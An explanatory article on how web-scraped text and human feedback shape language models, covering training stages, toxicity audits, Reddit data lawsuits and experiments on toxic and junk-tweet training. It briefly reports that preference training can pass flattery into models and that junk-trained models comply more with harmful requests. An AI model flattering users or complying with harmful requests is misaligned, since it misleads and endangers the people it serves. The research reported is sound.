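# Human Feedback and Web-Scraped Text: How a Language Model Gets Its Values and Its Faults

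## Two ways people shape a language model

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers write a procedure for training the model, rather than a rule for how it should answer a question about immigration or a list of every request it should refuse. Training adjusts the model's parameters (billions of internal numbers) until its outputs come closer to a target that people supply. Millions of people contributed to that target unknowingly by writing the web pages and forum posts that the model learns to imitate, and a far smaller number contribute deliberately by judging what the model then writes.

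These two influences enter at different stages, and most companies publish little about either. But the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole training sequence. The models are small by commercial standards, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, but they go through the main stages in the usual order.

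### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model has to predict every token from the ones before it. More exactly, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. That number determines the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

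loss = −log p(next token | preceding text)

If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1 (with natural logarithms). At 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then repeats this across trillions of tokens. To get the loss down, the model has to learn which words are common, and also grammar, facts, styles of argument, and which opinions tend to go with which kinds of writer.

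The formula has no term for whether the text is true, kind or useful. Suppose that on some forum, a newcomer's question gets a civil reply 70% of the time and an insult 30% of the time. A model that gives these replies probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would produce fewer insults, but its average loss is 1.39. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, including the frequency of insults. As long as developers keep this loss, the main way they can change what the model learns is to change the text.

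Ettinger and colleagues pretrained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources, with a large collection of academic PDFs. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, to teach it to handle long documents. They included instructions and worked reasoning in the first of these two batches to prepare the model for later training, so imitating the web and learning to be an assistant are less separate than the names of the stages suggest.

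The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may answer it, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

### Demonstrations and judgements

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example responses to prompts. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) defines the SFT loss as −log p(response | prompt), averaged over the dataset. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so this is the pretraining loss computed only on the response. SFT differs from pretraining in its text, which someone has selected to show how an assistant should write.

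There is much less demonstration data than web text. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused most of Olmo 3's post-training recipe and had 2.1 million SFT examples. About 300,000 of these came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and only 7,132 came from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. In WildChat, people wrote the questions and a model wrote the answers, so a demonstration isn't always written by a person. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that post-training once relied heavily on carefully crafted human answers, whereas people who write for it today mostly supply prompts or work on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

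Human feedback comes after this. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person, called a rater, says which is best. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and found that some projects had raters compare as many as nine answers at once, while others collected scores on particular attributes, written comments, or edits. Almost all the projects that trained large language models this way used crowdworkers in training or evaluation. Ordinary users also give feedback when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers, though Lambert notes that some companies use these clicks only to evaluate models.

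Developers can train the assistant on these verdicts in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict the verdicts, and its scores are then used to train the assistant. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the recorded pairs without a reward model. The replication in *Alignment Pretraining* used 150,000 pairs. Olmo 3 itself has one more stage, reinforcement learning in which many of the rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

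Imitating existing text takes most of the training time. Ettinger and colleagues report that the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days from start to evaluation, with roughly 47 spent on the base model and 9 on everything afterwards. They ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings.

Olmo 3 shows the order and size of the stages more clearly than it shows what hired raters contribute. Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, writes that as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how that data was collected. Many projects use another model as the judge instead of human raters. The leading companies have not made public how they divide the work between people and machines.

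### What a judgement adds to a text

Scraped text, demonstrations and feedback all come at least partly from people, but they involve people in different ways. Someone who posts on a forum writes for other readers, with no model in mind, while someone who writes a demonstration intends the model to copy it. A rater responds to something the model has already produced and may not write anything.

That last difference affects what a model can learn from training. Text of either kind gives the model only examples of what people wrote, while a comparison also includes an answer the model was prone to give and a person's verdict that it was worse. Comparisons also take less effort to collect because, as Lambert points out, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But comparisons need to be more up to date than scraped text. Models differ in the answers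 they tend to give, so developers want verdicts on answers from the model they are training or a closely related one.

A rater can also choose only among the answers the model offers. The preferred answer is merely better than the others, and all of them may be wrong. According to Kirk and colleagues, most projects gave raters no way to say that none of the answers was good.

Some data is hard to classify. An edit to a model's answer is both a judgement and a demonstration. Kirk and colleagues describe projects that used Reddit votes as a substitute for hired raters, which made social media users raters without their knowledge. Those votes belong with the scraped text, because the users were judging what other people had written and their votes record what one community liked to read.

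### What "values" means

Researchers have used the word "values" loosely when writing about language models, which invites confusion. Kirk and colleagues collected stated aims as vague as reducing "immoral" text or producing "pro-social" text, and found that values were often hard to distinguish from mere preferences for better writing. A usable definition has to name something researchers can measure. A model's expressed values are the positions it takes in its answers, the tone it uses, and the requests it refuses. Researchers can measure these without settling whether anything like a belief lies behind them.

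Bhatia and colleagues show how this works for positions. They drew up 550 questions that call for a judgement and not just a fact, 50 on each of 11 topics. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is one; "What is the current immigration rate?" would not qualify. The model under study answered each question five times, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Another model, GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The model's value on topic T is the average of those estimates:

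v(T) = average over questions and answers of [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

So the "value" is three numbers that add up to one. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and reported 92% agreement. That is decent, but the measure still depends on one model classifying another model's text.

Fine-tuning can change the positions a model expresses. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a machine-generated set of tasks, its neutral share rose by only 0.01 and its supportive share by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to promote a political position. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat's answers leaned neutral because they came from GPT-3.5, which is known for non-committal replies. Their study begins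 at post-training and leaves open how much of a model's position comes from pretraining.

Tone and refusals need other measures. Researchers often judge tone by a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude, hateful or abusive. For refusals, they count how often the model declines a request.

### "Garbage in, garbage out"

People who worry about scraped text often say "garbage in, garbage out", a phrase from early computing. It appeared in The Hammond Times, an Indiana newspaper, on 10 November 1957, in an article about the US Army's computer programmers. Word Histories' *'garbage in, garbage out'* (2022) reprints the article as the earliest use its author had found, and Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, 'Garbage In, Garbage Out'?* reports the same article from a search of newspaper databases. Several books credit George Fuechsel,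 an IBM instructor, but he remembered coming up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959, after the article appeared. William D. Mellin, the Army specialist who explained the phrase to the newspaper, did not claim to have invented it. The idea is older still. Atlas Obscura quotes Charles Babbage's bafflement, in the nineteenth century, at being asked whether his calculating machine would give right answers from wrong figures.

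Mellin was talking about sloppy programming, but by October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was applying the phrase to the information fed into the machine, which is how most people use it now. Mellin also said that mistakes persist because the machine "can't think for itself" and so cannot correct them. In December 1961, W. E. Patton complained in a letter to the Los Angeles Times that data-processing people hid behind the phrase, when a proper system ought to include controls that secure the right result.

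Applied to language models, the phrase covers two claims that people seldom separate. The weak claim is that a model reproduces the faults of the text it learned from, and the strong claim is that no later training can repair them. Mellin had no reason to distinguish the two, since his computer had no later training. A language model does have later training, called post-training, which is in effect the kind of control that Patton was asking for.

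The superficial alignment hypothesis is a more defensible version of the strong claim. It holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that post-training merely brings them out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make this precise in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They asked how short a program could be and still reach a set score on a task, given access to a model's parameters. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so they built short programs and used their lengths as upper limits. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training cut that size by several orders of magnitude.

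Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result does not measure values. Even if it applied to values, its implications would be unclear. If post-training only selects from what the model learned from its training text, it cannot add what that text lacked. But a small amount of selection might be enough to make a model's better behaviour more common than its worse behaviour, provided that the text contained both.

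The weak and strong claims require different experiments. To test the weak one, researchers can train models on different text and compare their outputs, or compare a base model's outputs with the text it was trained on. The answer will be a matter of degree, depending on which faults appear, how often, and after which prompts. To test the strong claim, that further training cannot permanently remove a fault, researchers can take a model with a known fault, train it further, and measure again. A single lasting repair would disprove the claim as a general rule, though it might still hold for particular faults. Even solid evidence that a base model produces foul language supports only the weak claim, because it doesn't show whether further training could fix the fault.

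A model might stop insulting people in ordinary conversation but still insult them when a user phrases a request oddly, or after somebody fine-tunes it again. Its expressed values would then have changed only under some conditions, and whether that counts as a repair depends on how the term is defined.

Raters' judgements have faults too. Lambert lists a preference for long answers and flattery among the biases that can pass from preference data into the finished model. A fault in an assistant's answers may therefore come from the web, the raters, or both, and one cannot tell which from the answers alone.

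## What web-scraped text contains, and how Reddit and Twitter posts enter it

When a model's answer is rude or wrong, people often suspect the web pages it learned from. For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can see what those pages contained, so researchers have instead examined public corpora, the collections of text that many developers use as a starting point.

Text enters these corpora through social media in several ways. A corpus may contain a Reddit thread, or only a newspaper article that somebody linked to in the thread. People who say that a company trained its model "on Reddit" could mean either.

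### How posts get into a corpus

A general crawl is the broadest route into training data. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, runs software that follows links from page to page, saves copies of the pages and gives them away. Developers then clean the result. C4, from Google, and FineWeb, from Hugging Face, are two cleaned versions that anyone can download. They can include shop catalogues, public forum threads and tweets quoted in news articles. Since 2024 Reddit has asked nearly all crawlers to stay away, but this doesn't remove the copies they saved earlier.

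Reddit users in effect selected the training text for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI collected pages that Reddit posts linked to, and kept a page only if the post had at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes). It never released the resulting dataset, WebText, so two outside researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, built a replica called OpenWebText with the same threshold. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes the replica as 38 gigabytes of text from about 8 million documents, all in English and longer than 128 tokens. GPT-3's training text included an expanded version of WebText alongside Common Crawl, books and Wikipedia.

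Three karma is a low threshold, because a new post starts with one point and needs only two upvotes to reach it. Votes also count the same no matter who casts them, so a link to a racist blog can pass on the votes of racists.

Developers have taken the posts themselves from archives. Pushshift, which Jason Baumgartner started in 2015, copied Reddit's posts and comments and let researchers download them in bulk. Its files record who replied to whom, the subreddit (one of Reddit's communities) and the score, details that a crawler's copy of the page may lose. They also include subreddits that Reddit later shut down. The Allen Institute used Pushshift for the Reddit portion of Dolma, the corpus behind its early Olmo models. Reddit cut off Pushshift's general access in 2023, but many people already had their own copies.

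Reddit now sells access to its posts and announced agreements with Google in February 2024 and with OpenAI that May. The National Law Review (2026) reports Reddit's complaint that Anthropic, unlike Google and OpenAI, took its content without a licence. A company with a licensed feed can train a model on the posts or have a finished model look up recent posts while answering a question. Looking them up doesn't change the model's parameters. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published how much of the feed it uses for pretraining. Other firms collect Reddit text from Google's search results, and Reddit has sued some of them. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026), the court in that suit accepted that Google's system for telling bots from people can count as an access control, even though any human visitor may read the same text.

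Twitter, which became X in 2023, ended free access to its feed of posts that year. In 2025 it changed its terms to forbid outside developers from training large models on its posts. The same company owns X and the chatbot Grok, and X uses public posts to train Grok by default. Grok can also search X while it answers, so an answer that resembles a post may come from a search rather than from training. The company has not said what share of Grok's training text comes from X.

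Anyone can search Olmo 3's training data, but the leading commercial developers tend to name only broad categories, such as public web pages, licensed data and users' conversations, without amounts. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers who release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, including the web domains that supplied the most text. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A list of domains can show that a company scraped Reddit, but not which subreddits it used or how heavily it weighted them.

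Courts are now considering whether a developer may scrape a forum without a licence. Reddit sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped posts, including some that users had deleted, to train Claude, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in March 2026. The distinction matters because fair use, the argument that helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, is a defence against copyright claims but not against breach of contract claims, as *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) points out. In September 2026 a judge largely rejected Anthropic's demurrer, a request to dismiss the case. The National Law Review attributes that ruling to the federal court, but this is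 almost certainly a mistake, because the case had left that court in March and Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) places the August argument before Judge Harold E. Kahn of the Superior Court. Reddit can proceed with its claims for breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition, and it may amend two others. No court has yet decided whether Anthropic is liable. It is also not obvious that Reddit should control the text at all. A scraping company that Reddit sued in a separate case argues that the posts belong to the users who wrote them, as Mathur-Ashton reports in *Data-Scraping Co. Says Reddit Must Face Counterclaims* (2026).

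### How much of the text is toxic

Researchers have counted toxic text more often than other faults, probably because a program can estimate toxicity from the words alone. In 2020 Gehman and colleagues did the first large-scale analysis of toxicity in GPT-2's training text. They scored every document in WebText and OpenWebText with Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. Under Perspective's definition, a text is toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. The researchers counted a document as toxic if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.5 of meeting that definition. Three of them also judged 100 OpenWebText documents by hand and agreed with the classifier 88% of the time.

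By this measure, 4.3% of WebText was toxic, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText. The higher rate in WebText is surprising because OpenAI had excluded a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits when building it. This doesn't show that the exclusions were useless, because the two corpora also cover different periods and share only about 29% of their documents.

Gehman and colleagues also used Reddit archives to trace where the links had appeared. At least 3% of OpenWebText, about 212,000 documents, came from links shared in subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted to users who ask for access). GPT-2's own training text, WebText, included at least 40,000 documents shared in r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which it had banned. Among documents that appeared in both corpora and came from news sites with existing reliability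 ratings, at least 12%, or 272,000, came from sites of low or mixed reliability. All these figures are minimums because WebText has no record of where its documents came from, and the lists of subreddits and rated sites were incomplete.

The figures also show only where the documents came from, which is a rough guide to what they contain. A link in r/The_Donald might lead to a racist blog or to an ordinary news report that members wanted to argue about. Documents from the banned and quarantined subreddits did contain much more toxicity than the rest, but it would be wrong to count all 212,000 as hateful.

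Since GPT-2, developers have moved to much larger corpora that come mostly from general crawls. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb and had GPT-4o label them. They define a page as toxic if it promotes a harm and "topical" if it reports on or discusses one. Under illegal activities, for instance, a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is toxic and IBM's explanation of ethical hacking is topical.

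| Share of pages labelled toxic | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

(A page can fall under more than one heading, so the rows add up to more than the total.)

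About half of the toxic pages in Common Crawl are sexual, largely pornography, and hate and violence account for one page in 500. C4 and FineWeb drop pages that contain words from a list of obscenities, which is probably why they have less sexual content. The same cleaning did not reduce the share of hate and may have raised it slightly, since it also removes many shopping pages, which increases the share of everything that remains.

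Topical pages, which discuss a harm without promoting it, made up 3.4% of Common Crawl, 6.8% of C4 and 10.6% of FineWeb. In C4 and FineWeb, the two cleaned corpora, they outnumbered pages that promote a harm by about three to one. An audit that searched for words like "suicide" or "terrorism" would therefore badly overstate how many pages promote harm.

The labels also contain errors. Mendu and colleagues had two specialists label 491 pages by hand and compared GPT-4o's labels with theirs. GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it labeled toxic were toxic. It did worse on particular harms. It found only 61% of the pages that promoted hate or violence, and when it reported self-inflicted harm it was right 59% of the time, though the test had only 12 pages with that harm. FineWeb's largest category in the table therefore relies on one of the least accurate labels. The researchers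 also chose the test pages to include plenty of harmful and borderline text. In a random sample nearly every page is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms could account for a good part of a 4% total. The audit also covers only English.

The two audits define toxicity differently, so the similarity between their figures (2.1% and 4.3% in one, a range of 2.1% to 4.1% in the other) is mostly a coincidence. When Mendu and colleagues ran Perspective API on their 491 pages, it flagged only 51% of what the specialists had called toxic. A polite guide to financial fraud is toxic by their definition but may contain nothing rude. Perspective API might also flag an argument about football for its swearing when their definition would not count it as toxic. Together, the audits support only the rough estimate that a few documents in every hundred are toxic by either definition.

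A few in a hundred is still a great deal of text. If 2% of a corpus as large as Olmo 3's were toxic, it would contain 118 billion toxic tokens, more than the whole of the later batch that its developers weighted towards mathematics and code. (This is only an illustration of scale. Neither audit measured Olmo 3's data, and a share of documents isn't the same as a share of tokens.)

Neither audit measured Reddit comments or tweets separately. Gehman and colleagues studied pages that Reddit users linked to, and Mendu and colleagues sampled the web at large. The closest figure for posts comes from a 2018 study of abuse on Twitter by Founta and colleagues, which Gehman and colleagues cite for an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of online content is abusive or toxic. The audits therefore don't establish the common belief that social media posts are the dirtiest part of a training corpus, though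 it may be right.

### False, trivial and machine-generated text

Toxicity figures are a poor guide to whether a text is true. A calm, well-written page can falsely claim that a vaccine causes an illness, and a classifier trained to spot rudeness will not flag it. Finding false text requires checking its claims against the facts, which nobody can do by hand for billions of pages.

Gehman and colleagues relied on reliability ratings for whole news outlets, which miss false articles in good newspapers and unfairly mark down true ones in bad newspapers. The ratings also don't cover forums. Less reliable sites tended to have a higher proportion of toxic documents, but the correlation was moderate (−0.35 between reliability and toxicity, on a scale where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). A developer who removed toxic pages would therefore remove some unreliable ones but leave many in place.

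The 2025 audit's closest measure of falsehood is its ideological harm category, which includes health disinformation and pseudoscience but also political radicalisation and bias. Mendu and colleagues' examples of toxic ideological text include a Reddit thread whose title asks, with an obscenity, why conservatives are the way they are. The title is hostile, but a question can hardly be false. The definition also depends on malice, so an outdated medical page, or a confident wrong answer from a well-meaning forum member, would probably count as safe. The share of the web that is untrue is surely higher than the 0.2% to 0.6% in the table, and no one has a good estimate of it.

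Some scraped text is trivial rather than offensive or false, but it still uses up training compute. Web pages are full of cookie notices, menus and near-identical product listings, and forums are full of replies that amount to "same here". A tweet about a picture means very little if a crawler saves only the words. Mendu and colleagues found that shopping sites made up a larger share of Common Crawl than of C4 or FineWeb, whose cleaning rules remove many of them. What counts as trivial depends partly on what the developer wants the model to learn. For example, a list of spare parts is useless for teaching it to write an essay but quite useful for teaching it what the parts are called.

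Machine-generated text was in crawls long before ChatGPT. When Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4 in 2021, they found that its largest single source was Google's patent site, and that some of the patents were machine translations from other languages. Others were scans that software had converted to text, garbling some words. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce fluent articles and forum comments in bulk. WebText and C4 date from 2019 or before, but FineWeb draws on crawls up to 2024, so it must contain some chatbot output.

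The share of web-scraped text that is machine-written is hard to establish. Programs that claim to detect such text judge by style and struggle when a person has edited it. Plenty of writing is also mixed, as when someone drafts a post and asks a chatbot to tidy it up. Machine authorship isn't always a defect, since an accurate machine translation of a patent may be better training text than a careless human summary.

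Chatbot output makes it harder to separate the two human influences on a model. A chatbot's style reflects the examples and ratings its developer used in post-training. If someone pastes one of GPT-3.5's non-committal replies into a forum and a crawler saves the page, the next base model learns, from what looks like ordinary web text, a manner that an earlier group of raters may have encouraged. It might also learn the earlier chatbot's invented facts. If a base model's training text is recent, one can no longer assume that its habits came from people writing for each other.

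### What forums supply that edited text lacks

Despite these faults, one reason to train on forums as well as encyclopaedias, textbooks and newspapers is that forums contain dialogue. An encyclopaedia article has one voice and no replies from readers. In a forum thread, somebody asks a badly worded question, somebody else asks what they mean, a third person answers, and a fourth says the answer is wrong. A chatbot has to deal with this kind of exchange. Judge Thompson's order in the Anthropic case, which Rijo quotes, describes Reddit's content as "a repository of natural human language discussions".

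Forums also contain first-hand accounts that no editor would commission, such as what the third week after a knee operation feels like, or which bolt tends to snap on a particular old car. Some of these accounts are wrong, but for many practical questions there may be no edited source, and other people with the same car can object in the thread.

Perspective API and similar classifiers overestimate toxicity in African American English and in sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Gehman and colleagues warn that a developer who removed text by its toxicity score could remove the work of African American writers. The same bias affects their audit, so some of the documents counted in the 2.1% and 4.3% may be civil text in a dialect the classifier misjudges. The audit will also have missed documents that are cruel in polite language.

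Reddit is a poor sample of humanity because its users skew male, as Gehman and colleagues note, and a karma threshold favours whatever a community's active members like. Text collected from many kinds of forum would better teach a model how people speak than text chosen by Reddit's voters. Commercial demand for Reddit's data is weak evidence of its value for training, because Google and OpenAI may be paying partly for new posts that their models can look up.

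Text from books is not necessarily cleaner. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a large collection of English books, and Gehman and colleagues found high levels of toxicity in that collection too. They suggest this is why GPT-1 produced toxic text more readily than the models trained on web pages. Fiction includes villains and quarrels, which can make its text toxic. A developer who replaced forum threads with novels would lose real conversations and might not lower the toxicity score.

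## How toxic and low-quality text becomes model behaviour

A model can produce toxic text fairly often even if only a few percent of its training documents are toxic. Researchers can roughly predict how often from the pretraining loss, and they have checked the idea by sampling from models and by training them further on text chosen for its faults. Shallow text, such as viral tweets, seems to damage models in a different way that is harder to explain.

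### Why a model matches its text

A short derivation shows why the pretraining loss is lowest when a model matches the frequencies in its text. Take every place in that text where a particular context c occurs, and let p(x | c) be the share of those places where x comes next. Let q(x | c) be the probability that the model gives to x. The average loss in that context is

average loss = −Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

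where the sum runs over all possible continuations. H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text itself is, so training the model cannot change it. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Training can therefore lower the loss only by bringing q closer to p.

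Suppose that 2% of the continuations in some context are insults. If a model rules them out altogether, its loss becomes infinite the first time an insult turns up. A model that is faithful to its text therefore produces an insult in about 2% of its samples. Over 25 independent samples, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 0.40

and over 100 samples it is 87%. A fault that is rare in any single answer is close to certain to appear in a product with many users.

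The 2% rate applies to one context, and the rate differs in others. Imagine a forum where 95% of replies are in calm threads, and 1% of those are insults. The other 5% are in quarrels, where 21% are insults. Insults then make up 2% of all replies. A model that has learned the difference has a 22% chance of producing at least one insult in 25 replies to a calm thread, and will almost always produce at least one in 25 replies to a quarrel. The average for a whole corpus is therefore a poor guide to the rate in any particular conversation, and users can raise or lower that rate by how they write.

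The argument applies to other faults too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that a model trained on conflicting sources may give different "facts" when a prompt is reworded slightly. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Li and colleagues that repetition in a model's output correlates with repetition in its training text. For *Layer of Truth* (2025), researchers continued training models on text with planted errors. A 3-billion-parameter model began naming Marseille as the capital of France. After longer training it still did, but it had also started to write as if posting on a travel forum, asking which neighbourhoods to stay in.

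Real models only approximate the formula. Most contexts longer than a few words occur once in a corpus or not at all, so the model has no frequency to match and must extrapolate from similar contexts. Developers also seldom sample from the model's full set of probabilities. A common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 90%, and discards the rest. This removes some rare faults and some rare good answers.

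### How often early models produced toxic text

In 2020 Gehman and colleagues tested the base models GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, cut each in half and used the first half as a prompt. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using nucleus sampling. The researchers scored the continuations with the same classifier and threshold they had used to audit the training text.

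Given a non-toxic prompt, GPT-2 had a 0.48 probability of writing at least one toxic continuation among 25. For the other models, this probability ranged from 0.44 to 0.60. Toxic prompts raised GPT-2's probability to 0.88, so the context had a large effect. CTRL accepts a label that tells it what kind of text to write. With the Wikipedia label and no prompt, it produced markedly less toxicity than the other models. But when it continued non-toxic half-sentences from the web, its probability was 0.44, not far below the rest.

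The 0.48 rate does not apply to ordinary web text, because Gehman and colleagues picked equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity. Half of the sentences were toxic as a whole, but only about 22,000 of the first halves, which served as prompts, were toxic. More than a third of the 77,000 "non-toxic" prompts must therefore have been the openings of toxic sentences. A model that matches its training text ought to produce toxic text after such openings. Some of the harmless-looking prompts that led every model to do so ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

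The tests without a prompt are easier to compare with the training text. In these tests, GPT-2 had a 0.33 probability of producing at least one toxic text in 25 samples. Every sample has the same starting point, so we can reverse the earlier calculation: 1 − (1 − r)^25 = 0.33 gives a rate r of about 1.6% per sample. In the audit, toxic documents made up 4.3% of GPT-2's training text. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, though they needn't agree, because one is for whole documents and the other for very short openings.

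Similar rates don't prove that the text caused the behaviour, so Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic documents from OpenWebText in one run and non-toxic documents in another. The table gives the probability that at least one of 25 outputs was toxic.

| | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
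| After further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Without a prompt, the rate of toxic output per sample rose from 1.6% to about 10% after training on toxic text and fell to about 0.4% after training on non-toxic text. This is good evidence that the text caused the change, because the two runs started from the same model and differed in their training text.

The non-toxic text did not bring the rate to zero. Some of the remaining toxicity is probably left over from the original training, and some may be the classifier's mistakes, since the researchers agreed with it on only 80% of the 100 outputs they judged by hand. Blocking a list of swearwords and slurs while the model wrote did much less. It lowered the figure for non-toxic prompts from 0.48 to 0.43, so a model can evidently be toxic without using the listed words. A method called PPLM, which steers the model with a toxicity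 classifier as it writes, lowered the figure to 0.17. But the researchers drew only 10 samples per prompt for PPLM, which gave it fewer chances to produce toxic text, and each sample took 14 seconds instead of 0.2.

These results come from older models that nobody would now offer to the public as chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on the same set of prompts, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. At 0.73% per sample, the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 is no more than 17%, whereas for GPT-2 that probability averaged about 57% over all the prompts. The comparison is only rough because OpenAI gave few details of how it sampled and scored the outputs. Meta's 2023 figures for Llama 2 show how much post-training can contribute to such a difference. On a test with prompts about minority groups, the base models wrote toxic text between 21% and 26%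 of the time, and the chat versions almost never did. The developers of today's leading models mostly report how often a model complies with harmful requests, so there seems to be no current figure comparable to GPT-2's.

### Training models on viral tweets

Text can be low-quality without being toxic. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) asked whether trivial, attention-grabbing posts damage a model's abilities. They started from a million public Twitter posts and defined junk posts in two ways.

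Under the engagement definition, a junk post had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the semantic definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts by content. Junk posts were conspiracy theories, clickbait, spam, boasts about expensive holidays and very brief posts without substance, while high-quality posts were thoughtful or informative. Three researchers who labelled a sample by hand agreed with GPT-4o-mini 76% of the time.

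Xing and colleagues then took four post-trained models, Llama 3 8B and three Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them for three passes over about 1.2 million tokens of tweets. They varied the share of junk from 0 to 100%. Afterwards they briefly fine-tuned every model on 5,000 supervised examples from Alpaca, so that a model would not fail the tests merely because it had stopped following instructions.

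The tests included ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, with the model told to reason step by step; RULER, which requires a model to find or combine pieces of information in a long text; and AdvBench, a list of harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers to AdvBench for risk, so a higher figure is worse. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, with E for the engagement definition and S for the semantic one:

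| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge, E | ARC-Challenge, S | RULER, E | RULER, S | AdvBench risk, E | AdvBench risk, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets | 77.2 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 76.6 | 89.7 | 93.8 | 68.0 | 83.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 77.6 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 89.6 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 77.6 | 79.0 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
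| 100% | 57.2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 84.4 |

As the share of junk tweets rose from 0 to 100%, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by 15 points under the engagement definition and by 9 under the semantic definition. The whole 9-point drop came between 80% and 100% junk, so replacing a fifth of the sensational tweets with better ones was enough to prevent it. Surprisingly, junk selected without regard to content lowered accuracy more than junk selected for its sensational content.

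(These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The version of October 2025, which most press coverage describes, gave a fall from 74.9 to 57.2 and dated the tweets to 2010. The revision dates them to 2021–2023 and has a stricter control group, since the earlier one admitted posts with up to 500 interactions. That is probably why its starting score is lower.)

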